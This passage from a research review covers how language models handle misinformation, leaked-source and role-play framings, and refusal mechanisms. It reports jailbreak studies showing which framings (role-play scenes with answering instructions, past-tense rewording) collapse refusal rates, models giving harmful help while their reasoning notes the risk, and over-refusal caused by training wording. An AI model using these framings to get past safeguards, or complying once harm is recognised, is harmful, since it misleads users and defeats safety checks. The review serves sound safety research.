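Citing a more prestigious source can also push models away from a claim, depending on how the claim is worded. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models on different kinds of claims and varied the prestige of the cited source. On clearly false claims, all four moved further toward the falsehood as prestige increased, and the shift reached 1 to 2 points on the paper's measure of stance when the source was the World Health Organization. On claims worded in absolute terms, all four moved further away from the claim as prestige increased. On merely overstated claims, the models responded differently from one another.

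None of these tests separates the effect of a leaked source from that of an ordinary expert source. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a similar prompt, which attributes false statements to both a journal and "verified documents", so the effects of the two can't be separated. The difference between a leak and an expert endorsement could matter because a leak often has no named author and its appeal depends more on secrecy than on credentials.

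In the 2025 audit, leaked documents scored higher than every other category, including the one for peer-reviewed sources and expertise. If models responded mainly to credentials, that category should have scored at least as high as leaked documents. This is some evidence against deference to authority as the main explanation, although the overlap between the audit's categories weakens it.

### Questions that take a claim for granted

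Ordinary users seldom cite a leak. They more often ask a question that assumes something false, and audits of such questions provide further evidence of how easily models accept a premise. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt asks about a claim, a leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt is meant to elicit misinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a repeated false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot also urges caution.

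*Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, April 2026) reported separate results for the three prompts. The audit tested one chatbot, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the war in Iran.

| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
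| Malicious | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The neutral prompt is a rough check on what the chatbot would otherwise say. In English, Le Chat repeated at least five claims when the question assumed them but avoided repeating them when asked neutrally. A complete lack of information can't easily explain this. Either the chatbot treated the user's assumption as evidence, or it answered the question without checking the assumption. The malicious prompts asked for items such as breaking news stories, so the responses to them look more like writing produced on request.

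With only ten claims, the 95% intervals for the English results are wide, at about 2% to 40% for neutral prompts, 31% to 83% for leading ones and 49% to 94% for malicious ones. The difference between leading and malicious prompts could easily be due to chance.

Other chatbots have done better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard in July asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Half the questions were neutral and half were leading, and the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. When a question assumed that Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected it. NPR reported the results for neutral and leading questions together, so readers can't tell how much the false assumptions mattered.

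One failure in the NPR test resembles a real-world insider framing. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI told the user that the claim came from a report by the magazine, which had published no such story. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Here the chatbot does seem to have accepted a forged source, because the user had not mentioned the magazine or asked for an article supporting the claim.

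### Conspiracy questions

For *“Just Asking Questions”*, FitzGerald and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology posed as a "casually curious" person who had heard a rumour and asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories. The paper's supplementary materials list the questions, several of which assume the conspiracy is real, such as why the CIA killed John F. Kennedy. Every chatbot presented false theories about Kennedy's death alongside accurate information and speculated about who was involved. The chatbots strongly opposed theories with racist or antisemitic elements.

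A chatbot that simply accepted false premises would have accepted both kinds of theory. The contrast suggests that the chatbots' safeguards responded more to how offensive a theory was than to whether it was false. But the study didn't test the chatbots without the curious persona, so the persona's own effect is unknown. The chatbots, which included ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok-2 Mini, are also now old.

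The Norwegian study *Norway’s deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on the attacks of 22 July 2011, in which a far-right extremist killed 77 people. Intelligence analysts wrote 104 prompts in Norwegian and 104 in English, ranging from neutral questions to role-play and questions with false premises. The 5,616 responses amount to three per prompt from each model. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 96%, with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 performing best.

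The models refused blunt requests, such as one for a tribute to the attacker, much more reliably than they caught conspiratorial assumptions in ordinary questions. Several confirmed or failed to correct a false claim that the attacker had no ties to a political party. They seem more likely to have accepted the claim, or failed to check it, than to have played along, because nobody had asked them to write anything false.

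Vatndal and colleagues also describe responses that reject a conspiracy theory and then credit the "legitimate concerns" behind it. A judge that looks only for an explicit denial would pass such a response. Several models that had refused to write an extremist slogan produced it when asked for a translation, sometimes with a warning. Their earlier refusals show that they had enough information to recognise the problem.

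The accuracy figures depend heavily on the graders. Two AI models, one from xAI and one from OpenAI, graded every response, and both companies also had models in the test. The graders' results differed by as much as 17 points, more than half the gap between the best and worst chatbots. The analysts manually checked the prompts with the highest failure rates, which helps catch responses wrongly marked as failures on those prompts but would not catch errors that both graders missed on the others.

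### Access to facts

Models judge claims much better when they are given reliable information. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that, with relevant summaries from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the best setup reached an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. Extra reasoning and ordinary web search were not enough.

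Web access is a much weaker test than a curated set of facts, because a search can return the same falsehood the user is asking about. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Over that year, companies added web access but also made chatbots decline fewer questions, so the increase can't be attributed to search alone.

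Comparing languages gives a better idea of how the available sources affect chatbots' answers. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested eleven chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, where state media dominate the search results. They also repeated falsehoods about Taiwan more often (35%) than falsehoods about the West (20%). Lin and Blachez suggest that international outlets cover Taiwanese news less, so there are fewer reliable reports to find. Models may also handle Mandarin differently for other reasons, but the pattern is what we would expect if they believe the sources they find.

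All of these results concern questions, and factual knowledge seems to help much less when a user asks for a false text. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested illogical medical requests about common drugs and found that models did not reliably resist them, even when the models had the knowledge to see the flaw. Le Chat granted eight of the ten malicious requests even though it had web access.

The 2025 audit's leaked-document prompts probably belong with these requests for false text, at least when they asked for supporting citations. The audit's colloidal silver claim is a much older health myth than its claim about COVID-19 vaccines and mpox. If the models had been relying on the prompt for information, the newer claim should have been noticeably easier to elicit, but the two success rates were almost the same. However, those rates combine every framing, and Hussain and colleagues do not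 report asking the models afterwards whether the claims were true.

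## What role-play changes inside a model

A model can write the same article whether it treats a leaked report as real or only plays along, so the text alone can't show which it did. Researchers have therefore begun to examine what a model computes before it answers. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured how differently four open models process harmful and harmless requests. Under role-play, most of that difference remained at the request, but only about a tenth remained where the answer begins. This is fairly good evidence that a framing can weaken the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it. It is weaker evidence about misinformation, because the study tested requests for harmful instructions, not false claims.

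### Hidden states and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes an internal state, called a hidden state, for each token. Kaneko and colleagues probed such hidden states in JailNewsBench.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers instead of thousands, and they averaged (5, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages, (4, 3), is a direction. Researchers can measure how far new states lie along this direction to see whether it correlates with harmfulness. They can also add it to a state while the model is running to test whether it affects the answer.

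### Recognising harm and refusing

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that they could change whether a model refused by changing its internal states along one direction. Later work has complicated their title's claim that refusal depends on "a single direction". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) placed the same text in twelve kinds of task, from drafting a message to labelling parts of speech. Refusal varied with the task, and the refusal directions for different tasks diverged.

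A direction that controls refusal doesn't necessarily represent harm, since models also refuse harmless requests. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

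Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the model's internal states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which the researchers took as a sign that the model's judgement of harm had not changed.

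The second result is less convincing than the first. In the comments on Zhao and colleagues' summary of the paper, a reader asked why "No" counted as a refusal when it answers the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply bring out refusal words, whatever they mean in context. If so, the direction would favour "No" here even if it had also changed the model's judgement. The first result doesn't have this problem, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word.

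Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak overall for jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. *HARC* (2026) partly differs, reporting that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. Both findings could be right if the harmfulness signal is strong at the request and fades by the end of the prompt.

Models' written reasoning also suggests that they can recognise harm and still comply. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that models in role-play sometimes gave harmful help even when their reasoning acknowledged the risk. Qin and colleagues connect this with moral disengagement, the psychological term for the ways people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. The analogy may not be apt. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached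 its answer, so hidden states are a useful check.

### Matched requests in four framings

Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public tests of model safety, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They put both versions into four role-play framings, drawn from academic threat analysis, military intelligence, security testing and historical research. The table gives refusal rates for the harmful requests. The framed rates are averages over the four framings.

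| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, framed | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Average refusal rates fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4% under the framings. Qwen3 refused no requests under any framing. The other three models refused most often under the historical framing, at rates of 13% to 21%, and at most 1.5% of the time under the academic one.

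Gemma's refusal rates for plain requests are probably too low. For the first three models, the researchers used a keyword search that can count a long response containing a refusal phrase as compliant if it also contains wording typical of instructions. In a later experiment on about half of the requests, a language model classified the responses instead, and Gemma's refusal rates were 98.8% for plain AdvBench requests and 67.4% for plain HarmBench requests. The framings therefore probably had a larger effect on Gemma than the table suggests.

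### How much of the difference survives

To look inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. They call the result a contrast. They calculated it at two positions: over the tokens of the request, and over the few standard tokens that introduce the model's answer. At each position, a score compares the contrast under a framing, δ, with the contrast for the same requests asked plainly, r:

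score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the framed contrast is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and a score near 0 means that almost nothing remains along that direction. (The researchers also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the plain contrast at both positions is the direction (4, 3) from before, then r · r = 16 + 9 = 25. A framed contrast of (4, 1) at the request would score (16 + 3) / 25 = 0.76, and one of (1, −0.5) at the start of the answer would score (4 − 1.5) / 25 = 0.10. The second score is low partly because the framed contrast is only 22% as long as the plain one, and partly because it points in a different direction.

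The real scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers, were close to these. They cover only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

| Model | At the request, refusal reversed | At the answer, refusal reversed | At the answer, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
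| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | no cases |

The pattern was the same on HarmBench, though scores at the answer were somewhat higher. They were 0.17 to 0.25 on the first three models when the framing reversed the refusal, and 0.35 to 0.40 when it did not.

The scores at the request were about as high when the framing failed as when it succeeded (0.83 and 0.80 on Llama, for example). Whether a framing worked therefore depended little on how much of the contrast remained at the request, and more on how much remained at the answer.

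Some framings left very few refusals. Under the academic framing, for example, Llama kept only four of its 457 AdvBench refusals. The researchers repeated the comparison with a shared reference direction and without these framings, and the gap at the answer remained every time.

The models' design guarantees some of the preservation at the request, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, so the high scores there are less impressive than they look. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after a request cannot affect the request's hidden states. Only the parts of a framing that come before the request, such as the persona, could have weakened the contrast there.

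A surviving contrast contains everything that differs on average between the harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, so it can't be equated with a judgement that a request is harmful. Nobody independently checked the harmless counterparts, and one of them turned out to be harmful. A low score doesn't rule out information about harm, which could still be present in a form that the score doesn't capture.

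### Persona, scene and answering instructions

A scene usually comes with instructions about how to answer, as in the imagined-world instruction of the 2025 health audit. To separate the effects of scene and instructions, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each framing into a persona, a scene around the request, and instructions that set the task and format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and a language model judged whether each response gave substantive harmful help.

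Averaged over the four models, adding a scene to instructions for answering raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the instructions to a scene raised it by 53.7 points, and adding a persona to the combined scene and instructions raised it by another 12.4 points.

Each part had a much smaller effect by itself. On the three models other than Qwen3, the harmful compliance rate for plain requests was 13.9%. A persona alone raised it by 3.7 percentage points, a scene alone by 5.4, and answering instructions alone by 12.5. A scene and answering instructions together raised it to 65.8%, compared with the 31.8% expected if their effects simply added up (13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5).

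A ranking of framings can therefore depend on the answering instructions that come with them. A story might have little effect in one study but a large effect in another that also tells the model how to answer. This is another reason to be cautious about the audit's ranking, and it may help explain why role-play did not stand out in JailNewsBench.

Harmful compliance also differed between combinations with nearly the same refusal rate. On the same three models, the refusal rate was 23.6% with a persona and a scene, and 23.7% with a scene and instructions. Harmful compliance was 50.5% in the first case and 65.8% in the second. Counting only refusals would have made the two combinations look equally effective.

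The judge marked about 16% of its labels as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects assuming that all of those labels, and every label for a response that was neither a refusal nor harmful help, were wrong in the most damaging way. The scene would still have raised harmful compliance by at least 9.9 points and the instructions by at least 17.9, but the persona could have lowered it.

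### Putting the lost difference back

These measurements show that the contrast and refusal weaken together, but they don't establish that one causes the other. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by adding the lost difference back to the hidden states just before the answer, leaving the prompt unchanged. At the best setting for each framing, Llama again refused every request that the framing had stopped it from refusing. Qwen2.5 recovered only about 71% of its lost refusals under the academic framing on AdvBench. On Qwen3, tested with fewer settings, the edit raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage points under the security-testing framing but by only 0.2 under the military one. An edit in the opposite direction weakened refusal of plain requests.

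The states just before the answer can therefore control refusal, at least in these models. It is less clear that the framings worked because the contrast was lost. The researchers calculated the edit from the same requests they tested it on. More importantly, a strong edit towards refusal might make a model refuse anything, whether or not it had detected the harm.

A related set of edits suggests that this is a real problem. The researchers shifted the models' internal states towards their average without the role-play scene, then tested the edit on new harmful and harmless requests. On Llama, refusal rose by 59.2 points for harmful requests and 33.5 points for harmless ones. On Gemma, it rose by 74.6 and 87.4 points respectively, so the edit seems to have restored refusal in general, largely regardless of whether a request was harmful.

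Llama's average combines very different results from the two layers tested. At one layer, the edit cut harmful compliance by 25 to 31 points and raised refusal of harmless requests by only about one point. At the next, it cut harmful compliance by 71 to 91 points but raised refusal of harmless requests by about 66. Some selective repair may be possible, but here the stronger effect came with a lot of over-refusal.

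The researchers also looked for the parts of Llama that carry the effect of the scene, concentrating on attention heads, which move information between tokens. Replacing the outputs of three heads with those recorded without the scene reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points and barely changed refusal of harmless requests. It isn't clear what these heads do. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scene from analysing it, but the effect also changed when the request for analysis was reworded. They also could not trace how the heads influence later parts of the model, so the study identifies only some of the components involved.

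### How far the results extend

The four main models are small and open, and the detailed search covered only Llama 3.1 8B with one framing. Under the security-testing framing, the larger Llama 3.1 70B still refused 64.8% of AdvBench requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8B model, although the two figures come from different judging methods. Where the framing succeeded on the larger model, the scores followed the same pattern, at 0.74 for the request and 0.07 for the answer.

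Reasoning before answering did little to reduce Qwen3's harmful compliance under the framings, which was still 91.1% on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that models refused requests for misconduct far more often when instructed to assess the request first, so extra reasoning may help mainly when it is directed at the harm.

For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests also came with a short system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and the framed requests did not. This difference probably isn't the main explanation for the pattern, because Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, and the experiment on personas, scenes and instructions kept the system message constant.

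When the harmless requests came with a scene and answering instructions from the security-testing framing, Llama gave useful help in only 14.3% of its responses. The judge classed 57.4% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and found harmful content in 31.4%. The framing may have led Llama to include harmful material that wasn't requested, or the judge may have mistaken legitimate security advice for harmful content. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell which. If the framing was responsible, part of what they count as harmful compliance would come from the framing and not from the request inside it.

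A model that can no longer refuse may still play its role poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray villains less faithfully than good characters, and have the most trouble with traits such as deceit and manipulation. Safety training apparently still affects the writing after a model has accepted a role. This might make a model cast as a propagandist less persuasive, but there is little sign of this in JailNewsBench, where role-play articles were about as harmful as those from the other jailbreaks.

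The largest gap for this report is that Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure scores for misinformation, which could look quite different. A request for dangerous instructions is usually recognisable as harmful from its topic, but a request for an article about a vaccine is harmful only if the claim is false, so the model has to detect the falsehood first. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction can differ between categories of risk.

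### What a model treats as true inside a role

If playing a role changed what a model internally treats as true, the model might stop recognising misinformation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether roles have this effect, using 15 characters from the past, ten of them real historical figures. For each character, they collected false statements that people of the time believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

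The researchers then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. When instructed to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs changed little. Even after further training on 300 examples of the character's conversation, the scores rose by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen3 8B.

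The score after that training was 0.43 on Llama, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average for false statements. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may be responding partly to how plausible a statement sounds. That would matter for misinformation, since a convincing false claim might also start with a relatively high score.

Behavioural tests gave a similar result. When challenged, the Llama models trained on a character defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements. They often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

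Heavier training had larger effects. A more thorough method of character training raised the probe's score by 0.12 on Llama, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In Llama, such training raised the probe's score for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. But framings do not retrain a model, so the small changes from prompting are better evidence of how framings work.

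In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger shifts from prompts alone. They replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. They then scored answers to yes-or-no questions along a "factuality" direction. The scores stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

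Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations. The direction hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name.

In another test, Gemma played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and the direction shifted back and forth with the side it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a lasting change in what the model knows, so the chakra conversation does not show that Gemma's beliefs changed. They also show that a probe can easily mislead. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few reversed answers, a direction that had separated true answers from false ones also reversed. It had apparently been tracking which answer the situation called for.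 They then built a direction that did not reverse on "opposite day", but the conversations still reversed it.

The two studies are hard to compare. They used different models, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements about the world, while one of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations was about the model itself. The conversations in the Lampinen study also attributed a series of false claims to the model, which a description of a character does not. This may be the most important difference, because a model that has already made several such claims may be more likely to continue in the same way.

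For alternate-reality framings, both studies suggest that a model can write a false claim as part of a story while its internal representation of what is true changes little, which fits playing along better than belief. Insider framings could work differently because a leaked report doesn't signal that it is fiction. In that respect, it is closer to the chakra conversation than to the story about the sun. Neither study tested a leaked report, but a fairly simple experiment could measure the same false claim after a supposed leak, after an openly fictional story and with no framing. If only the leak moved the claim towards the probe's true side, the model would more plausibly be treating the leak as evidence, provided that the probe had first passed something like the opposite-day test.

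## What refusal training learns from the wording of its examples

Measurements inside a model can show where refusal fails, but not why training left it so easy to disrupt. The most likely reason is that models learn to refuse partly from the wording of the training examples, not only from the harm in them. Experiments that change the examples support this explanation fairly directly for grammar and stock refusal phrases. The evidence on fictional and insider framings is indirect, because none of those experiments trained a model on either.

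### Two explanations from 2023

Much of the later work starts from two explanations in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but some prompts bring these aims into conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction the model has learned to follow. The second is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more varied text than its safety training, so it can carry out some requests that resemble none of its refusal examples. One example in the paper is a request for an article suited to a particular fake-news site, which the model may know from its general training even if no safety example mentioned it.

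The two explanations lead to different predictions about framing. If objectives compete, a fictional framing works because training rewards storytelling, and an insider framing works because training rewards summarising documents. Both should still work to some extent after developers add refusals of similar prompts, because training still rewards helping. If the problem is limited generalisation, a framing works only while the safety examples lack anything like it. Kaneko and colleagues make a version of this argument about sparse fake-news data. Role-play jailbreaks spread publicly soon after ChatGPT's release, so developers have had years to collect refusals for them. Leaked-document prompts may be less well covered, but companies don't publish enough data to check.

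Wei and colleagues' role-play results fit limited generalisation better. Their most successful role-play prompt worked on 75% of 32 harmful requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, and they cite signs that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play, so it had apparently learned to refuse the framing whether or not the request was harmful. Each of the 32 harmful requests still succeeded on Claude with at least one other kind of attack.

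The paper argues that larger models will not solve either problem, because the conflict between objectives is built into training and new abilities create new kinds of request that refusal training must cover. Its results are more encouraging for ordinary prose framings. The same role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4.

It is hard to tell from success rates which of the two explanations applies. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reasonably assigns educational and research framings to competing objectives, but a teaching prompt could equally succeed because the safety examples didn't cover it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, since GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary. Researchers can run a better test on open models, because they can change the examples and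 train again.

### Harmless wording that triggers refusal

Much of the wording in a harmful request is usually harmless. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, asking for help and mentioning a video are both harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to treat such harmless wording as a cue to refuse.

The researchers extracted the cues by giving GPT-4o harmful requests from a safety training set. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each request and rewrote the request with only the harmful content removed. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents legally. The researchers checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten request, and repeated the extraction if it would not. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions,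 each less similar to the original cue.

Xue and colleagues trained two small models to refuse the harmful requests and answer harmless ones, by minimising a weighted total:

α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

The loss is higher when the model assigns the desired reply a lower probability, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The table gives refusal rates for the harmless prompts with α at 0.2. The Llama 3 model is a version modified to stop refusing.

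| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted cue | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the prompts became less similar to the training requests. Llama 2, which Meta had already trained for safety, showed the same pattern before the new training, so that training isn't the only cause. But the least similar prompts are also vaguer and sound less suspicious. In the filing-cabinet example, the least similar prompt doesn't mention the cabinet. An overcautious model that responded to risk rather than wording could therefore show some of the same decline.

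The researchers also compared hidden states. For each prompt in Koala, a set of ordinary user requests, they found the cues with the most similar states, using the cosine of the angle between two states, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Prompts that the model refused were closer to the cues than prompts it answered were. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison used the last token, and Zhao and colleagues had found that states at the end of a prompt cluster by whether the model goes on to refuse. The model in this test refused about 95% of the cues, so a refused prompt may resemble them only because the model is about to refuse both.

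Retraining is more informative. If harmless wording has become a refusal cue, teaching the model to answer prompts with that wording should help. Xue and colleagues replaced the usual harmless examples, about 22,000 general instructions, with 248 examples built from the cues. These are the results for Llama 3:

| Harmless training examples | Ordinary requests refused | School maths refused | Harmful requests answered |
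|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 5.0% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 57.2% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Built from the cues | 21.1% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The general instructions are a poor baseline because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is broken. It is better to compare the cues with their reworded versions. When the researchers built the harmless examples from the versions with details dropped, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The harmless examples therefore had to resemble the harmful requests in wording to prevent over-refusal.

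### The form of the refusal

Over-refusal also depends on the replies in the training examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used the same 256 unsafe requests throughout and changed only the replies. A typical reply opens with a stock refusal and then explains what is wrong with the request. They trained copies of several base models on different versions of these replies, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below.

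| Training reply | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 2% | 39% |
| Neutral thank-you, then explanation | 2% | 44% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then explanation | 2% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 2% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4% | 80% |

Dropping the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless lookalikes that the model answered. Surprisingly, the neutral thank-you caused almost as much over-refusal as the stock refusal, even though it contains no refusal. Any fixed opening seems to give the model an easy pattern to associate with surface features of the request. Dropping the stock refusal sometimes made the model slightly less safe. On a second set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 2% to 6% when the model was trained on explanations only.

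To test whether refusal was linked to particular words, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training examples whose request contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the share of harmless prompts containing it that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when a different word was chosen, so only about six points are specific to "money". The effect was in the expected direction for all five words, but with 50 prompts per word, some of the differences amount to only three answers.

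### From over-refusal to jailbreaks

If harmless wording can trigger a refusal, removing that wording from a harmful request might remove the refusal too. Over-refusal is therefore relevant to framing, since a story or a leak replaces much of the wording of a plain request. But the refusal would disappear only if the model needs to detect both the harm and the wording, or if it relies on the wording alone. A model might instead refuse when it detects either one, in which case it would still refuse the reworded request because of the harm.

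The two retraining studies had different results on whether making a model less sensitive to superficial wording also makes it comply with more harmful requests. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, teaching Llama 3 to answer prompts with the cues also raised its compliance with harmful requests, from 1.4% to 8.0%. With reinforcement learning the rise was larger, from 8.2% to 25.3%. This suggests that the model had relied on the cues for some correct refusals, although the rates come from a keyword search, which can overstate harmful compliance. Kim and Kim found that removing the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal but left harmful compliance on four jailbreak-style tests almost unchanged, at 20% compared with 21%.

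The evidence on deceptive content is also mixed. Compliance fell sharply when prompts in JailNewsBench named the task as fake news, and when prompts to GPT-5.5 in DeflectBench mentioned a campaign. But Cuevas and colleagues found that removing milder wording increased compliance only a little. Adding a cue can therefore cause refusal, but that doesn't establish that a harmful request without one would succeed.

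### Harmful requests in the past tense

The best-known test of whether refusals depend on familiar wording is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), which used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests but 57% of the past-tense versions on the first attempt, which is the fairer comparison, and 88% within twenty attempts. Other models' twenty-attempt rates varied widely, including 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 70B judged the responses instead of the original judge, GPT-4o's twenty-attempt rate was 65%.

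Future-tense questions also got past refusals more often than direct requests on every model, though less often than past-tense ones. GPT-4o complied with 61% of them within twenty attempts. Some of the effect therefore probably came from turning a command into a question rather than from the tense.

The past-tense attack was consistently weaker on disinformation than on hacking or fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that disinformation requests contain more conspicuous words. Treating the past tense as a framing of misinformation is also a problem, because someone who asks how people spread a false claim is asking for an account of what they did, while the original request may have been for the false post. Rewording the request then changes its goal, and a truthful answer may be appropriate.

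To see whether training could close the gap, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data.

| Share of past-tense refusals in training | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
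| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is good evidence for limited generalisation, because adding examples of the missing kind fixed the failure on requests the model had not seen. It is less clear what the model learned. Some of the improvement may come from refusing more of everything, as the last column suggests. The model could also have learned to treat the past tense as a cue to refuse, which the study cannot rule out because it did not measure refusals of harmless questions about history.

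Recognizing that a request might be harmful did not always lead a model to refuse it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, complied with 78% of the past-tense requests within twenty attempts. In successful attacks, the summary of its reasoning often mentioned the possible harm and then treated the question as historical. However, its answers tended to be less specific, and not all would count as harmful under OpenAI's rules.

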